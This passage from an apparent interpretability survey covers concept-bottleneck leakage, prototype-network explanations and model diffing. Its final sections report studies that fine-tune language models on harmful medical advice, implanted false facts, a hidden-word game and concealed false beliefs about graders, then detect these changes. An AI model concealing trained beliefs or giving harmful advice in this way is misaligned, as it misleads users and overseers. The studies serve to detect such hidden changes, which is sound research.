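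With $\varepsilon$ = 0.5, it can't distinguish them and the divergence is 0. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.25, half the divergence adds 0.5 to the bound. If it distinguishes them perfectly, the bound is at least 1, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. A high divergence is therefore a warning, but it doesn't measure the error. For example, drawings and photos are easy to tell apart, but a stripes vector might work on both.

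Calculating the divergence requires no concept labels for the task, so it is practical for few-shot use. Across pairs of image sets from Elements, it correlated above 0.9 with the change in the concept vectors' error between the two sets. For CUB and Broden, the correlation was above 0.85, but two collections allow only four pairings, two of which pair a collection with itself.

The CUB test also took the positive examples of each concept from one collection and the negative examples from the other. A probe could therefore separate them perfectly by learning to recognise the collection instead of the concept, and this design would cause part of any increase in error as the collections became more different. The matched concepts weren't always equivalent either, since the test matched "upperparts" in CUB with "body" in Broden.

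### When a vision-language model supplies the labels

Using the task's own images avoids the shift, but then the labels may be wrong. Let $c$ be the true label of a concept, $\tilde c$ the label from the vision-language model, and $\hat c$ the score of a projection fitted to $\tilde c$. At the best fit, the remaining error $\hat c - \tilde c$ averages to zero when multiplied by any activation $f_j$. The error that matters is $\hat c - c$, and for this

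$$E[(\hat c - c)f_j] = E[(\hat c - \tilde c)f_j] + E[(\tilde c - c)f_j] = E[(\tilde c - c)f_j]$$

The projection is also the best fit for the true concept only if the last average is zero for every $f_j$. This happens when the labels are accurate or when their mistakes are unrelated to the activations. If a model labels every photo of water "boat", its mistakes are related to the activations for water, so the boat vector partly represents water.

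Random flips don't quite satisfy the condition, because they lower the average label of images with the concept and raise that of the others. Flipping a quarter of the labels changes the averages from 1 and 0 to 0.75 and 0.25. But images with the concept still have the higher average, which is why the bottleneck trained on noisy labels did so well.

Schmalwasser and colleagues detect systematic mistakes by measuring the average size of the label errors and how strongly the errors correlate with each activation. This requires true labels for some of the task's images. On both Elements and CUB, the mistakes of all three vision models correlated significantly with many activations, while random flips correlated with no more activations than expected by chance.

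The correlation doesn't rank the labellers well, though. On Elements, Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation (0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), and Schmalwasser and colleagues call it the preferred choice by that criterion. But the fixed rule classified only 4% of images correctly with Grounding DINO's labels. A correlation ignores the size of the errors, which the average in the formula takes into account. The two measures have to be considered together, and even then the finished concepts are worth testing.

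### Leakage

A concept score can give the right yes-or-no answer and still carry information about the class beyond what the concept means, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a classifier has to distinguish zebras from horses, and one of its concepts is "four legs". The true answer is always yes, so it doesn't help tell them apart. But if the score is 0.8 for every zebra and 0.9 for every horse, a classifier can separate them perfectly with a threshold of 0.85.

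Correcting the concept by hand then makes the classifier worse. A user who knows that a zebra has four legs might raise the concept's value from 0.8 to 1.0, and the classifier's prediction would change to "horse".

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure task leakage for each concept as

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{I(\text{score};\, \text{class}) - I(\text{true concept};\, \text{class})}{H(\text{class})}$$

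Mutual information $I$ is how much information one variable gives about another, and $H$ is uncertainty, here about the class. A negative result counts as zero. In the example, the true concept carries no information about the class and the score carries one bit, the class's entire uncertainty, so the leakage is 1. A similar formula measures leakage between concepts, which occurs when two scores share more information than the true concepts do.

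Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead ask what the scores $\hat c$ add about the class $y$ once all the true concepts $c$ are known:

$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

Makonnen and colleagues estimate the two terms by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores. In the example, this leakage is one bit. Adding "stripes" to the list reduces it to zero because the true concepts then determine the class, but Moreau and colleagues' measure still gives "four legs" a leakage of 1. Makonnen and colleagues' measure shows whether the scores contain information missing from the whole list, while Moreau and colleagues' is closer to showing whether a particular score represents the concept it is named after.

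Makonnen and colleagues tested their method for estimating leakage mainly on synthetic data in which they controlled the leakage. The estimates mostly fell when the leakage did, but a few were negative, which is impossible for leakage. Their datasets had 500 to 10,000 examples, each with true concept labels, so the method is hard to apply with 16 photos per class.

Debole and colleagues use a simpler test. They train classifiers on the concepts least correlated with the class, first using the concepts' true labels and then the bottleneck's scores. If the scores do better, they contain information about the class that the true labels don't. Using this and other measures on three datasets, Debole and colleagues found that class accuracy and concept quality were not strongly correlated.

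Leakage and concept alignment are separate problems. In one of Schmalwasser and colleagues' tests, the concepts had no errors, but the trained classifier still scored 0.56 for leakage on an existing measure. With the fixed rule, that score is zero by definition, however wrong the concepts are.

### Attempts to prevent it

One remedy is to train the final classifier on the true concept values, so it never learns to use the extra information. This lowers accuracy when the concepts don't fully determine the class. In Moreau and colleagues' tests on 15 bird species from CUB, a bottleneck trained this way reached 66.2% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for the same network without a bottleneck.

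Moreau and colleagues add the task leakage to the training error as a penalty. They also let each concept affect a class score through a learned curve rather than only a straight line, so the concept scores needn't carry extra information to make up for an overly simple classifier. On news articles with photos from four categories, the penalty lowered average task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%. The full method reached 79.3% accuracy on the birds.

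They then replaced the predicted concept scores with the reference values, one concept at a time. Only their method kept improving. A rival method with high leakage got worse, as we would expect from the horse example.

This is good evidence that the penalty does something useful, but the reference values for the news articles were similarity scores from CLIP and a text encoder. If those scores for "athletic performance" already differ between articles about food and music, the formula counts the difference as part of the concept. The penalty also works on one concept at a time. On the news articles, the full method's task leakage averaged 0.005 per concept across 195 concepts. If each concept leaked different information, the leakage could add up to 0.975 of the uncertainty about the class.

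Tapli and colleagues address the redundancy of linear layers by putting a non-linear step inside the concept projection. With this step in place, using random words as concepts lowered accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes by about 25 points. The choice of concepts therefore matters more than before, but accuracy with random words was still around 60%, compared with 1% for guessing.

To recover lost accuracy, Tapli and colleagues train the final classifier to imitate one without a bottleneck. This raised accuracy from 82.27% to 85.47%, compared with 91.30% for the classifier it imitated. That classifier does not use the named concepts, so imitating it could encourage leakage. They say this still needs investigation.

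They also propose checking the list of concepts before training. Their score is the entropy of the 100 strongest concept activations in an image, after converting them to probabilities. It is lower when a few concepts dominate, and its maximum is $\ln 100$, or 4.61. On the ImageNet classes, relevant concepts averaged 3.66, Roman law 4.50 and random strings 4.57. But on CUB, attributes people chose for birds scored 4.31, not far below Roman law at 4.49. Beaks and feathers apply to many birds, so good concepts can have high entropy. The score can reject an absurd list but can't confirm that the names are right.

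### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. If "scales" isn't on the list, a classifier restricted to the listed concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles, and users will usually prefer an accurate model. On this view, leakage is benign if the representation retains what the list misses and keeps the information about each named concept in a separate part that a person can correct.

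Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on CUB with only 22 concepts, using a bottleneck with 500 additional unnamed activations. Training also penalised the classifier for predicting the wrong class when the named scores were replaced with their true values. The model reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a bottleneck whose classifier had learned only from true concepts. It recognised the concepts about as well, and correcting them by hand still improved its predictions, so leakage doesn't have to make corrections harmful.

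The argument that it also doesn't make the model less interpretable is weaker. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each class in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, compared with 4.5 between two runs of the stricter model and 2.0 without the extra penalty. But many small weights can together affect the class score more than a few large ones. Suppose the scores for five named concepts have weights of 0.5, 500 unnamed activations have weights of 0.1, and all vary independently with the same variance. The five largest weights all belong to named concepts, but the unnamed activations contribute four times as much to the variance of the class score.

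Espinosa Zarlenga also claims that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions when the list of concepts is incomplete, which seems wrong for a strict bottleneck. If its scores contain only the named concepts, they account for all its predictions, including the mistakes, but they can't account for the true class. The leaky model is more accurate because it uses something nobody has named, which could well be grass if all the training photos of zebras show grass.

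### Which claims hold up?

If a bottleneck has no unnamed activations or other side routes, its predictions depend on the concept scores by construction. That doesn't establish that the scores measure the named concepts. Claiming that the classifier recognises zebras by their stripes also requires that the stripe score track stripes in the task's own photos, and that the classifier use the score because it tracks stripes, not because of other information it leaks.

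Testing both takes a modest amount of labelling. With 100 hand-labelled images, half showing the concept, a measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 3 points, which is precise enough to expose a concept recognised only 56% of the time. For 20 concepts, this takes up to 2,000 yes-or-no answers. That is far more work than labelling 16 photos per class, so few-shot users will be tempted to skip it, but the labels are needed only for testing.

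Researchers can also use the same labels to replace the predicted scores with true ones and check whether accuracy improves. If accuracy falls, the classifier was probably using leaked information, or the true values may be on a different scale from the scores it learned from. If accuracy rises, the classifier uses at least some of the concepts roughly as their names suggest. A rise doesn't verify every concept, because improvements from "stripes" and "hooves" can hide a "mane" score that measures grass. Replacing one concept at a time can reveal this if the test photos include zebras on sand, where there is a mane but no grass.

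## Do few-shot classifiers designed to be interpretable explain their decisions?

A concept bottleneck has to learn how much each concept counts for each class, which is hard to learn from a handful of photos. Prototype classifiers compare the new image with an average of the class's examples, so they don't have to learn any weights for a new class. The comparison also serves as the explanation, since an image is classified as a zebra because it resembles the example zebras. Two few-shot methods make this comparison concept by concept, so a user can see which resemblances counted.

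### The nearest average

The standard version, prototypical networks, dates from 2017. An encoder $f$ turns each example into a vector, and the prototype of class $k$ is the average over its set of labelled examples $S_k$:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i \in S_k} f(x_i)$$

A softmax over the negative distances $-d(f(x), p_k)$ gives the class probabilities, so the class with the nearest prototype gets the highest probability. The encoder learns from many practice tasks built from other classes. A "5-way 5-shot" task has five classes with five labelled examples each.

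If the distance is squared Euclidean distance, then

$$-\|f - p_k\|^2 = 2\,p_k \cdot f - \|p_k\|^2 - \|f\|^2$$

The last term is the same for every class, so this is a linear classifier whose class embedding is the prototype. It has the weakness described earlier. If all the zebra examples stand on grass, their average also encodes the grass.

### One distance per concept

COMET, a method that Cao, Brbić and Leskovec (2020) introduced in *Concept Learners for Few-Shot Learning*, splits the comparison up. Each concept $j$ is a mask $c^{(j)}$ of zeros and ones that selects part of the input, such as the pixels around a bird's beak or the genes that share a function. Each concept has its own embedding $f^{(j)}$ and its own prototype for each class, $p_k^{(j)}$, which is the average embedding of the masked examples. The class score is minus the sum of the distances:

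$$\text{score}_k = -\sum_j d\big(f^{(j)}(x \circ c^{(j)}),\; p_k^{(j)}\big)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the input by the mask, number by number. Suppose COMET has to decide whether a bird is a raven or a crow from two concepts:

| Concept | Distance to raven | Distance to crow |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Wing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The softmax gives raven a probability of 88%. To explain this, COMET ranks the concepts by their inverted distance to the raven prototype, so a small distance means high importance. The wing comes first, with 1/0.5 = 2, and the beak second, with 1/2.0 = 0.5. But the wing is equally close to both classes and has no effect on the choice between them. The quantity that decides is the difference between the distances:

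$$\ln\frac{p(\text{raven})}{p(\text{crow})} = \sum_j \big(d_{\text{crow}}^{(j)} - d_{\text{raven}}^{(j)}\big) = 2.0 + 0$$

All of it comes from the beak. COMET's importance therefore measures how typical of a raven each part is, and doesn't explain why the model didn't answer "crow". In the extreme case, a concept whose embedding was the same for every input would have a distance of zero and the highest possible importance. Fixing this would take little extra computation, since the model already computes all the distances.

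Cao and colleagues tested COMET's importance scores on a task that classified mouse cells into types using 190 concepts, each a group of genes with a related function. For each cell type, they used statistics on the true labels to find the groups whose genes were unusually active or inactive, then checked how many of these appeared among COMET's 20 most important concepts. On average 71% did, compared with about 11% for 20 concepts drawn at random. This is a strong result, better than the raven example would suggest. But the reference list describes the cells rather than the model, so the result supports the plausibility of the explanations more than their faithfulness. It would also help to compare each cell type's ranking with another type's list, in case a few broad gene groups rank high for every type.

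The accuracy results give less support to the concept names. With one example per class, COMET reached 79.4% on the cells, compared with 64.5% for prototypical networks. When Cao and colleagues replaced the gene groups with random sets of genes, keeping the sets that scored as most important on validation data, accuracy was still 77.2%. So about 85% of the gain over prototypical networks remained without any biologically meaningful concepts.

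For birds, the beak score can also reflect other parts of the photo. To save time, Cao and colleagues ran the whole photo through the network and applied the mask to the output. They argue that this makes little difference because the network's filters are local, and accuracy was similar. But in the usual four-layer design, each output value can depend on a 46-pixel-wide square of an 84-pixel-wide photo, enough to include most of the head and some of the background. When a part isn't visible, COMET substitutes the prototype of the whole image, and Cao and colleagues note that whole-image similarity often reflects the surroundings.

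### Concepts that nobody named

Ji, Wei and colleagues (2025) dropped the masks in *Interpretable Few-Shot Image Classification via Prototypical Concept-Guided Mixture of LoRA Experts*. Their model, LE-ProtoPNet, learns 312 concept vectors from classes with plenty of labelled photos. It also learns small corrections to a pretrained image encoder. Each correction is a low-rank adapter, which adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices to a weight matrix $W_0$. For a matrix of 768 by 768, a rank of 8 reduces the numbers to learn from 589,824 to 12,288. The model has three adapters, or "experts", and a gate that mixes them differently for each image patch, partly according to the concept vectors. All of this is frozen before the new classes are introduced.

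For each new image, LE-ProtoPNet compares every patch with every concept vector, turns the similarities into shares with a softmax, combines neighbouring patches, and keeps each concept's maximum over the image. The result is a vector $h$ of 312 concept scores. Averaging these over a class's examples gives the prototype $\bar h_k$, and the cosine with the prototype scores the class:

$$\cos(h, \bar h_k) = \sum_j \frac{h_j\,\bar h_{k,j}}{\|h\|\,\|\bar h_k\|}$$

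Each term is one concept's contribution, so up to this point the explanation adds up exactly. Then the method adds a second vector $e$ to $h$, which it pools from several layers of the encoder without consulting the concept vectors. The product in the numerator becomes

$$(h + e)\cdot(\bar h_k + \bar e_k) = h\cdot\bar h_k + h\cdot\bar e_k + e\cdot\bar h_k + e\cdot\bar e_k$$

and only the first of these four terms compares concepts with concepts. The heat maps shown to the user display concept activations, so they leave the rest out. On birds, including $e$ raised one-shot accuracy from 79.8% to 83.4% and five-shot accuracy from 91.7% to 92.1%. It is a side route of the kind that lets information leak past a concept bottleneck.

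To keep the concepts distinct, Ji and colleagues add a loss that they say enforces orthogonality, meaning that the concepts should be perpendicular to one another. With $A_i$ for the activation of concept $i$, $C$ for the number of concepts and $\kappa$ for a temperature, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_i \log\frac{\exp(A_i/\kappa)}{\sum_k \exp(A_k/\kappa)}$$

This formula contains no angles between concept vectors. As printed, it also favors the wrong outcome, because it is smallest when no concept stands out. With two concepts, it equals 0.69 if both are equally active and 1.20 if their shares are 90% and 10%. The code may well do something more sensible. Ji and colleagues report that the loss improves accuracy by up to 1.8 points on birds, but not how perpendicular the concept vectors became. Even perfectly perpendicular vectors can be meaningless, as the random ones earlier showed.

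### Where the accuracy comes from

Ji and colleagues claim relative gains of 4.2% to 8.7% over earlier self-explaining models in 5-way 5-shot tests. Their detailed results give a wider range when the comparison is with the best rival on each dataset:

| Dataset | LE-ProtoPNet | Best rival | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS (everyday objects) | 86.4% | 79.7% | 8.4% |
| CUB (birds) | 92.1% | 86.1% | 6.9% |
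| DTD (textures) | 76.2% | 73.2% | 4.0% |
| Stanford Cars | 92.2% | 88.7% | 4.0% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 89.1% | 87.2% | 2.2% |
| mini-ImageNet (general photos) | 87.2% | 87.4% | −0.2% |

These are still good results, but about two thirds of the improvement on birds had little to do with concepts guiding the adapters. Fine-tuning the whole encoder gave 86.1% accuracy, and the mixture of adapters gave 90.2% before Ji and colleagues connected it to the concept vectors. Accuracy was also suspiciously sensitive to the number of concepts. On mini-ImageNet, one-shot accuracy was 81% with 312 concepts but only 73% to 75% with 100, 400, 500 or 1,000.

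Beyond accuracy, Ji and colleagues' evidence of interpretability is one figure with three photos of birds. They named the five strongest concepts in a labelled photo. They called concept 65 "red feather", and the other four names refer to the colouring of the head, the area around the eyes, the flank and the wings. One unlabelled photo of the same species shares four of the five concepts. Another shares three and has a lower similarity score, which they attribute to the viewing angle hiding the red feathers. The account is sensible, but they chose the names after seeing the pictures. Concept 65 could respond to red feathers, to anything red, or to the edge of a wing. Recolouring the feathers would be a simple way to test this.

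### Does "this looks like that" hold up?

Both designs guarantee how the similarities combine into a score, apart from the vector $e$. Neither guarantees that a similarity comes from the thing the user is looking at. Researchers have studied this gap mostly in ProtoPNet, the 2019 network that popularised such explanations and from which LE-ProtoPNet takes its name. ProtoPNet trains on full datasets, but it makes the same kind of claim. It stores prototypes that are vectors of actual training patches and, as *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) sets out, scores prototype $p_j$ by its best match among the patch vectors $z_l$ of the new image:

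$$a_j = \max_l\, \log\frac{\|z_l - p_j\|^2 + 1}{\|z_l - p_j\|^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A linear layer then combines the scores. The user sees the training patch next to the matching patch.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, altered photos of birds to make a prototype match a different place, so that a bird's head, for example, would match another bird's stomach. They changed each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice. This worked for at least one of the five strongest prototypes in 99.5% of 200 photos with one encoder and 93.0% with another. Training on such altered images reduced the rates to 34% and 27%, but also lowered accuracy by about 20 points. Deliberate noise can fool nearly any image network, so I wouldn't conclude much about ordinary photos from this result alone.

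The second experiment tested a problem that could more easily arise by accident. The training photos of 100 of the 200 bird species were saved as heavily compressed JPEG files, which leaves faint artefacts. Three networks scored 80% to 82% on test photos with the same pattern of compression, but 45% to 50% on uncompressed test photos. Only the photos of the 100 affected species differ between the two tests, so if the networks initially did equally well on both halves, accuracy on those species fell to between 9% and 18%. The explanations had shown matching parts of birds, with no sign that compression mattered. Few-shot prototypes are especially vulnerable to this problem because five photos of a new class will often come from one camera or one website. Adding random compression during training nearly closed the gap in accuracy, but someone would first have to suspect that compression was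 the cause.

### Does the highlighted patch drive the match?

ProtoPNet draws a box around the area that matches a prototype, but a patch vector late in the network can depend on pixels far outside that box. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured the effect by leaving every pixel in the box alone and altering the others so as to weaken the match as much as possible. These are the results on birds:

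| Model | Fall in similarity | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet, repaired | 1.7% | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| TesNet, repaired | 0.1% | 82.6% | 81.5% |

TesNet, a later prototype network, measures similarity by projection instead of distance, and Sacha and colleagues suspect that this is why its similarities hardly change. This difference in measures makes the first column hard to compare across models. ProtoPNet's similarity changes sharply with small shifts near a perfect match. With $\epsilon$ = 0.0001, it drops from 4.6 to 2.4 when the squared distance rises from 0.01 to 0.1. TesNet's accuracy still fell by almost six points, which suggests that pixels outside the box affect its predictions too.

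The repair for ProtoPNet hides random rectangles of the training photos. It also runs each photo through the network a second time with everything outside the highlighted area blacked out, and penalises any change in the similarity map. Hiding rectangles alone reduced ProtoPNet's fall in similarity to 5.0%, and it was the only repair used for TesNet. Unlike the defence against deliberate noise, these repairs did not reduce accuracy on unaltered photos.

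Later work has changed how the box is drawn. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, object that ProtoPNet stretches a small similarity map over the photo, which assumes that each position in the map still corresponds to the same position in the photo. They instead trace the similarity back through the network to the pixels, and check the result by adding random noise outside the highlighted area. This test is milder than searching for the most damaging change, and closer to what a user needs to know about normal photos.

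Even a correctly placed box doesn't show what the network responds to inside it. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of these models, points out that a match could rest on colour, shape or both. A vision-language model could describe the patch, but the survey warns that its description may not match the classifier's reasons. *ProtoQuant* (2026) uses Sacha and colleagues' benchmark and also checks meaning by measuring the share of a prototype's ten most similar patches that show the same annotated part, such as a wing. A high share supports the label "wing", but it doesn't show whether the match rests on the wing's shape, its colour or both.

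Such checks also need a baseline. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) took points that people had annotated with a part and measured how often at least one of the ten most similar prototypes had that part in its name. For birds, the rate was 66%. But if one prototype in ten had "wing" in its name, ten prototypes drawn at random would include at least one of these 65% of the time.

For LE-ProtoPNet, the same approach would mean changing the photo outside the area highlighted for "red feather", then changing only the colour inside it, and recording the concept's score and the class score after each edit. If the label is right, the first edit should barely change the concept's score and the second should lower it. Whether the class score also falls depends on how much the other concepts and $e$ contribute to the match.

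## What do concept vectors from a fine-tuned language model show?

A language model that writes free text has no fixed list of classes, so it has no class embeddings to compare with a concept vector. Fine-tuning may also have changed its answers in ways nobody thought to check. Concept vectors can show which concepts are active while the model writes, but those concepts may have been just as active before fine-tuning. Researchers therefore compare the fine-tuned model with the original, an approach called model diffing.

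### What the final model can't show

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, fine-tuned language models on harmful medical advice. They describe the smallest, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, in most detail. Before fine-tuning, it recommended urgent care 29% of the time on 93 prompts about urgent symptoms. Fine-tuning lowered this rate by 9 to 29 percentage points (95% confidence interval). They also trained a placebo model on correct medical advice with the same settings, and its rate didn't change significantly. The drop therefore came from the bad advice rather than from training on medical text in general.

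They then trained a single sparse autoencoder on activations from both models and ranked its dictionary entries by how much their average activation had changed. Eight of the 20 entries that changed most had weakened. None of those eight was among the fine-tuned model's 20 most active entries, so someone who examined only that model would have missed them. This is partly inevitable, because an entry that weakens drops in a ranking by activation. But the missing concepts may be what matters if a model has stopped recommending urgent care.

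The names of the entries are less convincing. Ciaperoni and colleagues chose them by reading the ten prompts that activated each entry most. One weakened entry is named "acute injuries, burns and toxic exposures", and one that fine-tuning introduced is named "poisoning, overdose and traumatic injury emergencies". These names cover nearly the same subject, so fine-tuning may have moved a concept from the first entry to the second.

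The causal test covered the whole third-to-last layer, where the two models' activations differed most. Copying the original model's activations into the fine-tuned model at that layer raised the urgent-care rate by 11.8 points, while copying them at the third layer from the start had no significant effect. The change in behaviour therefore depends on the late layer, but the test doesn't show which of that layer's named entries matter.

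### Reading the average difference

A simpler method needs neither a dictionary nor any examples of the fine-tuning data. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call it the Activation Difference Lens. They run 10,000 samples of ordinary text through both models and record the middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words). For each position $j$, they average the difference over all the texts:

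$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x)\big)$$

If the difference for one text is a constant shift plus a part that varies with the text and averages to zero, averaging over 10,000 independent texts shrinks the varying part by a factor of 100. The average is then mostly the shift that fine-tuning added regardless of subject.

The next step is to translate $\bar\delta_j$ into words, using two methods. The first passes the vector through the model's output layer to see which tokens it makes more likely. The second, Patchscope, inserts a scaled copy of the vector into a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeating a token, and records which token the model predicts. For a model that had learned a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, the results included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". A language model acting as judge rated between 20% and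 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens as relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the kind of test model.

Finally, they steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the difference $\bar\delta_j$ at every token while it answers unrelated prompts. They use the largest multiple that still gives coherent text. The steered text generally resembles the fine-tuning data, so the vector carries information about those data. For example, when they asked the cat model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered answer included cat coffee. Because steering exaggerates the difference, it doesn't show how strongly the difference affects normal answers.

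Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned harmful advice, six played a game in which they had to hide a word, and one was the cat model. An investigating agent, built on GPT-5, had to work out what each model had learned. Some agents received the tokens and steered answers, while others could only read ordinary answers and question the models:

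| Information | Questions allowed | Found the general subject | Found specific details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation difference | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation difference | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The advantage is large even when the agent asks no questions. Minder and colleagues describe the agent as over 30 times better at finding details, but that ratio is unreliable. One model out of 33 would be 3%, so the 1% presumably counts individual runs. With five runs per model, 1% is only one or two runs out of 165.

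Other methods describe activations in sentences instead of single tokens. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests one that learns to describe the original model's activations and is then applied to the fine-tuned model's. This creates the same mismatch as using a dictionary learned before fine-tuning on a fine-tuned vision model.

### Does the trace affect predictions?

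To find out, Minder and colleagues undid the change along $\bar\delta$ and kept the rest of the fine-tuned activation:

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

The replacement value comes from the original model's run on the same text. The test covered three models, with results averaged over three sets of false facts. The replacement made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three models. On ordinary text, it improved predictions for Qwen3 1.7B and a Llama 3.2 model but made them slightly worse for Gemma 3 1B.

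As a stricter control than a random direction, Minder and colleagues repeated the test with 64 vectors, each the difference between the original model's activations at two random places in chat text. These vectors had almost no effect on Qwen and Llama. On Gemma, they did about as much harm on ordinary text as removing the trace did, so Gemma's result for ordinary text is inconclusive. The researchers suspect that Gemma's activations had changed so much that replacing almost any part of them was disruptive.

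They interpret the trace as overfitting, since the fine-tuning documents all share a subject and the model can reduce its training error by shifting toward that subject everywhere. Suppose "cake" makes up 1% of the words in the fine-tuning documents but 0.001% of ordinary text. For a model that ignored context, raising the probability of "cake" from 0.001% to 1% everywhere would lower the average loss per word by 0.059 on the documents and raise it by 0.010 on ordinary text, but training on the documents alone doesn't penalize that increase.

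If this is right, adding ordinary text to the training data should weaken the trace, and it did. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents already reduced it a lot. With equal numbers of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. The models, especially Llama, also learned the false facts less well, which may explain some of the weakening.

A fainter trace doesn't have to mean that the model has lost the concept. It may have learned to use "cake" only in texts about baking, and averages over unrelated text would then miss it. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, recovered more by comparing the models' outputs. For each possible next token $v$ after a text $x$, they compute the change in its score before the softmax:

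$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

They then count how often each token is among the 100 with the largest increases, typically at 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts. They found more relevant tokens this way than with the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture they tried, including the one with two ordinary texts per fine-tuning document. So some signs of the subject could still be detected on unrelated text after mixing.

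They also applied the method to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that had learned 52 false beliefs about how AI systems grade answers and been trained to hide them. The method found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate" matched the belief that graders prefer recipes with chocolate. Some matches are loose, such as "Tech" for a belief about following technological progress. With 52 beliefs to choose from, some tokens could match by chance, so a fair control would match the same tokens against a list of beliefs the model had never learned. A token also gives only the subject of a belief. "Kotlin", the name of a programming language, doesn't reveal the belief that graders penalise a particular kind of Kotlin code.

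Finding changes in behaviour may not require comparing scores or activations. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that an improved method in which a language model describes the differences did about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders. But finding that two models behave differently doesn't show which internal concepts are responsible.

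Safety research often uses narrowly trained models as test cases. If overfitting gives these models an artificially strong trace, a method that succeeds on them may fail on a model trained on varied data. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace from ordinary chat training. When they compared a final test model with the version from before chat training, the narrow subject still dominated the difference, even though the difference also included everything chat training had changed. They recommend mixing as much unrelated text into the training of such test models as possible without losing the behaviour under study.

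### Features that only seem new

Chat training changes many things at once, so an average difference isn't very informative, and researchers have used crosscoders instead. A crosscoder gives each dictionary entry a single activation $f_j$ for both models but a separate direction for each:

$$\tilde h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

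If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ is close to zero, the entry seems to be unique to the chat model. Earlier work took such entries to be concepts that chat training had introduced. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual training loss can produce such entries even when both models have the concept.

The loss includes a penalty of $\lambda f_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$, which causes two problems. First, it can shrink a weak direction to nothing. Suppose an entry has an activation of 1 whenever its concept occurs, and the concept's true strength in a model is $m$. The crosscoder then chooses the length $d$ that minimises

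$$(m - d)^2 + \lambda d$$

which is $m - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda$ = 0.4, a concept with a strength of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.2 in the original gets lengths of 0.8 and 0. It looks entirely new, although the original model had it at a fifth of the strength.

The second problem is that the penalty doesn't favour a shared entry over two separate ones. If both models represent a concept with the same direction $d$, the penalty for one shared entry is $\lambda f(\|d\| + \|d\|)$. The penalties for two separate entries, one for the chat model and one for the original, are $\lambda f(\|d\| + 0)$ and $\lambda f(0 + \|d\|)$, which add up to the same amount. Minder and colleagues found pairs like this, with a cosine of 1 between their directions.

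To detect such entries, they measured how well each supposedly new one explained the original model's activations. They fitted a multiplier

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \big\|\beta f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x)\big\|^2$$

and divided it by the corresponding multiplier for the chat model. The ratio is near 0 for an entry that only the chat model uses and near 1 for one that both use equally. To separate the two problems, they repeated the fit on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its reconstruction error. In a crosscoder for the original and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 entries that seemed unique to the chat model failed these tests.

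A different training rule, BatchTopK, largely avoids both problems. It drops the length penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch, so duplicate entries compete for places. The entries it found only in the chat model were also easier to interpret. One responded strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?", which suggests it detects questions about the model's own experiences.

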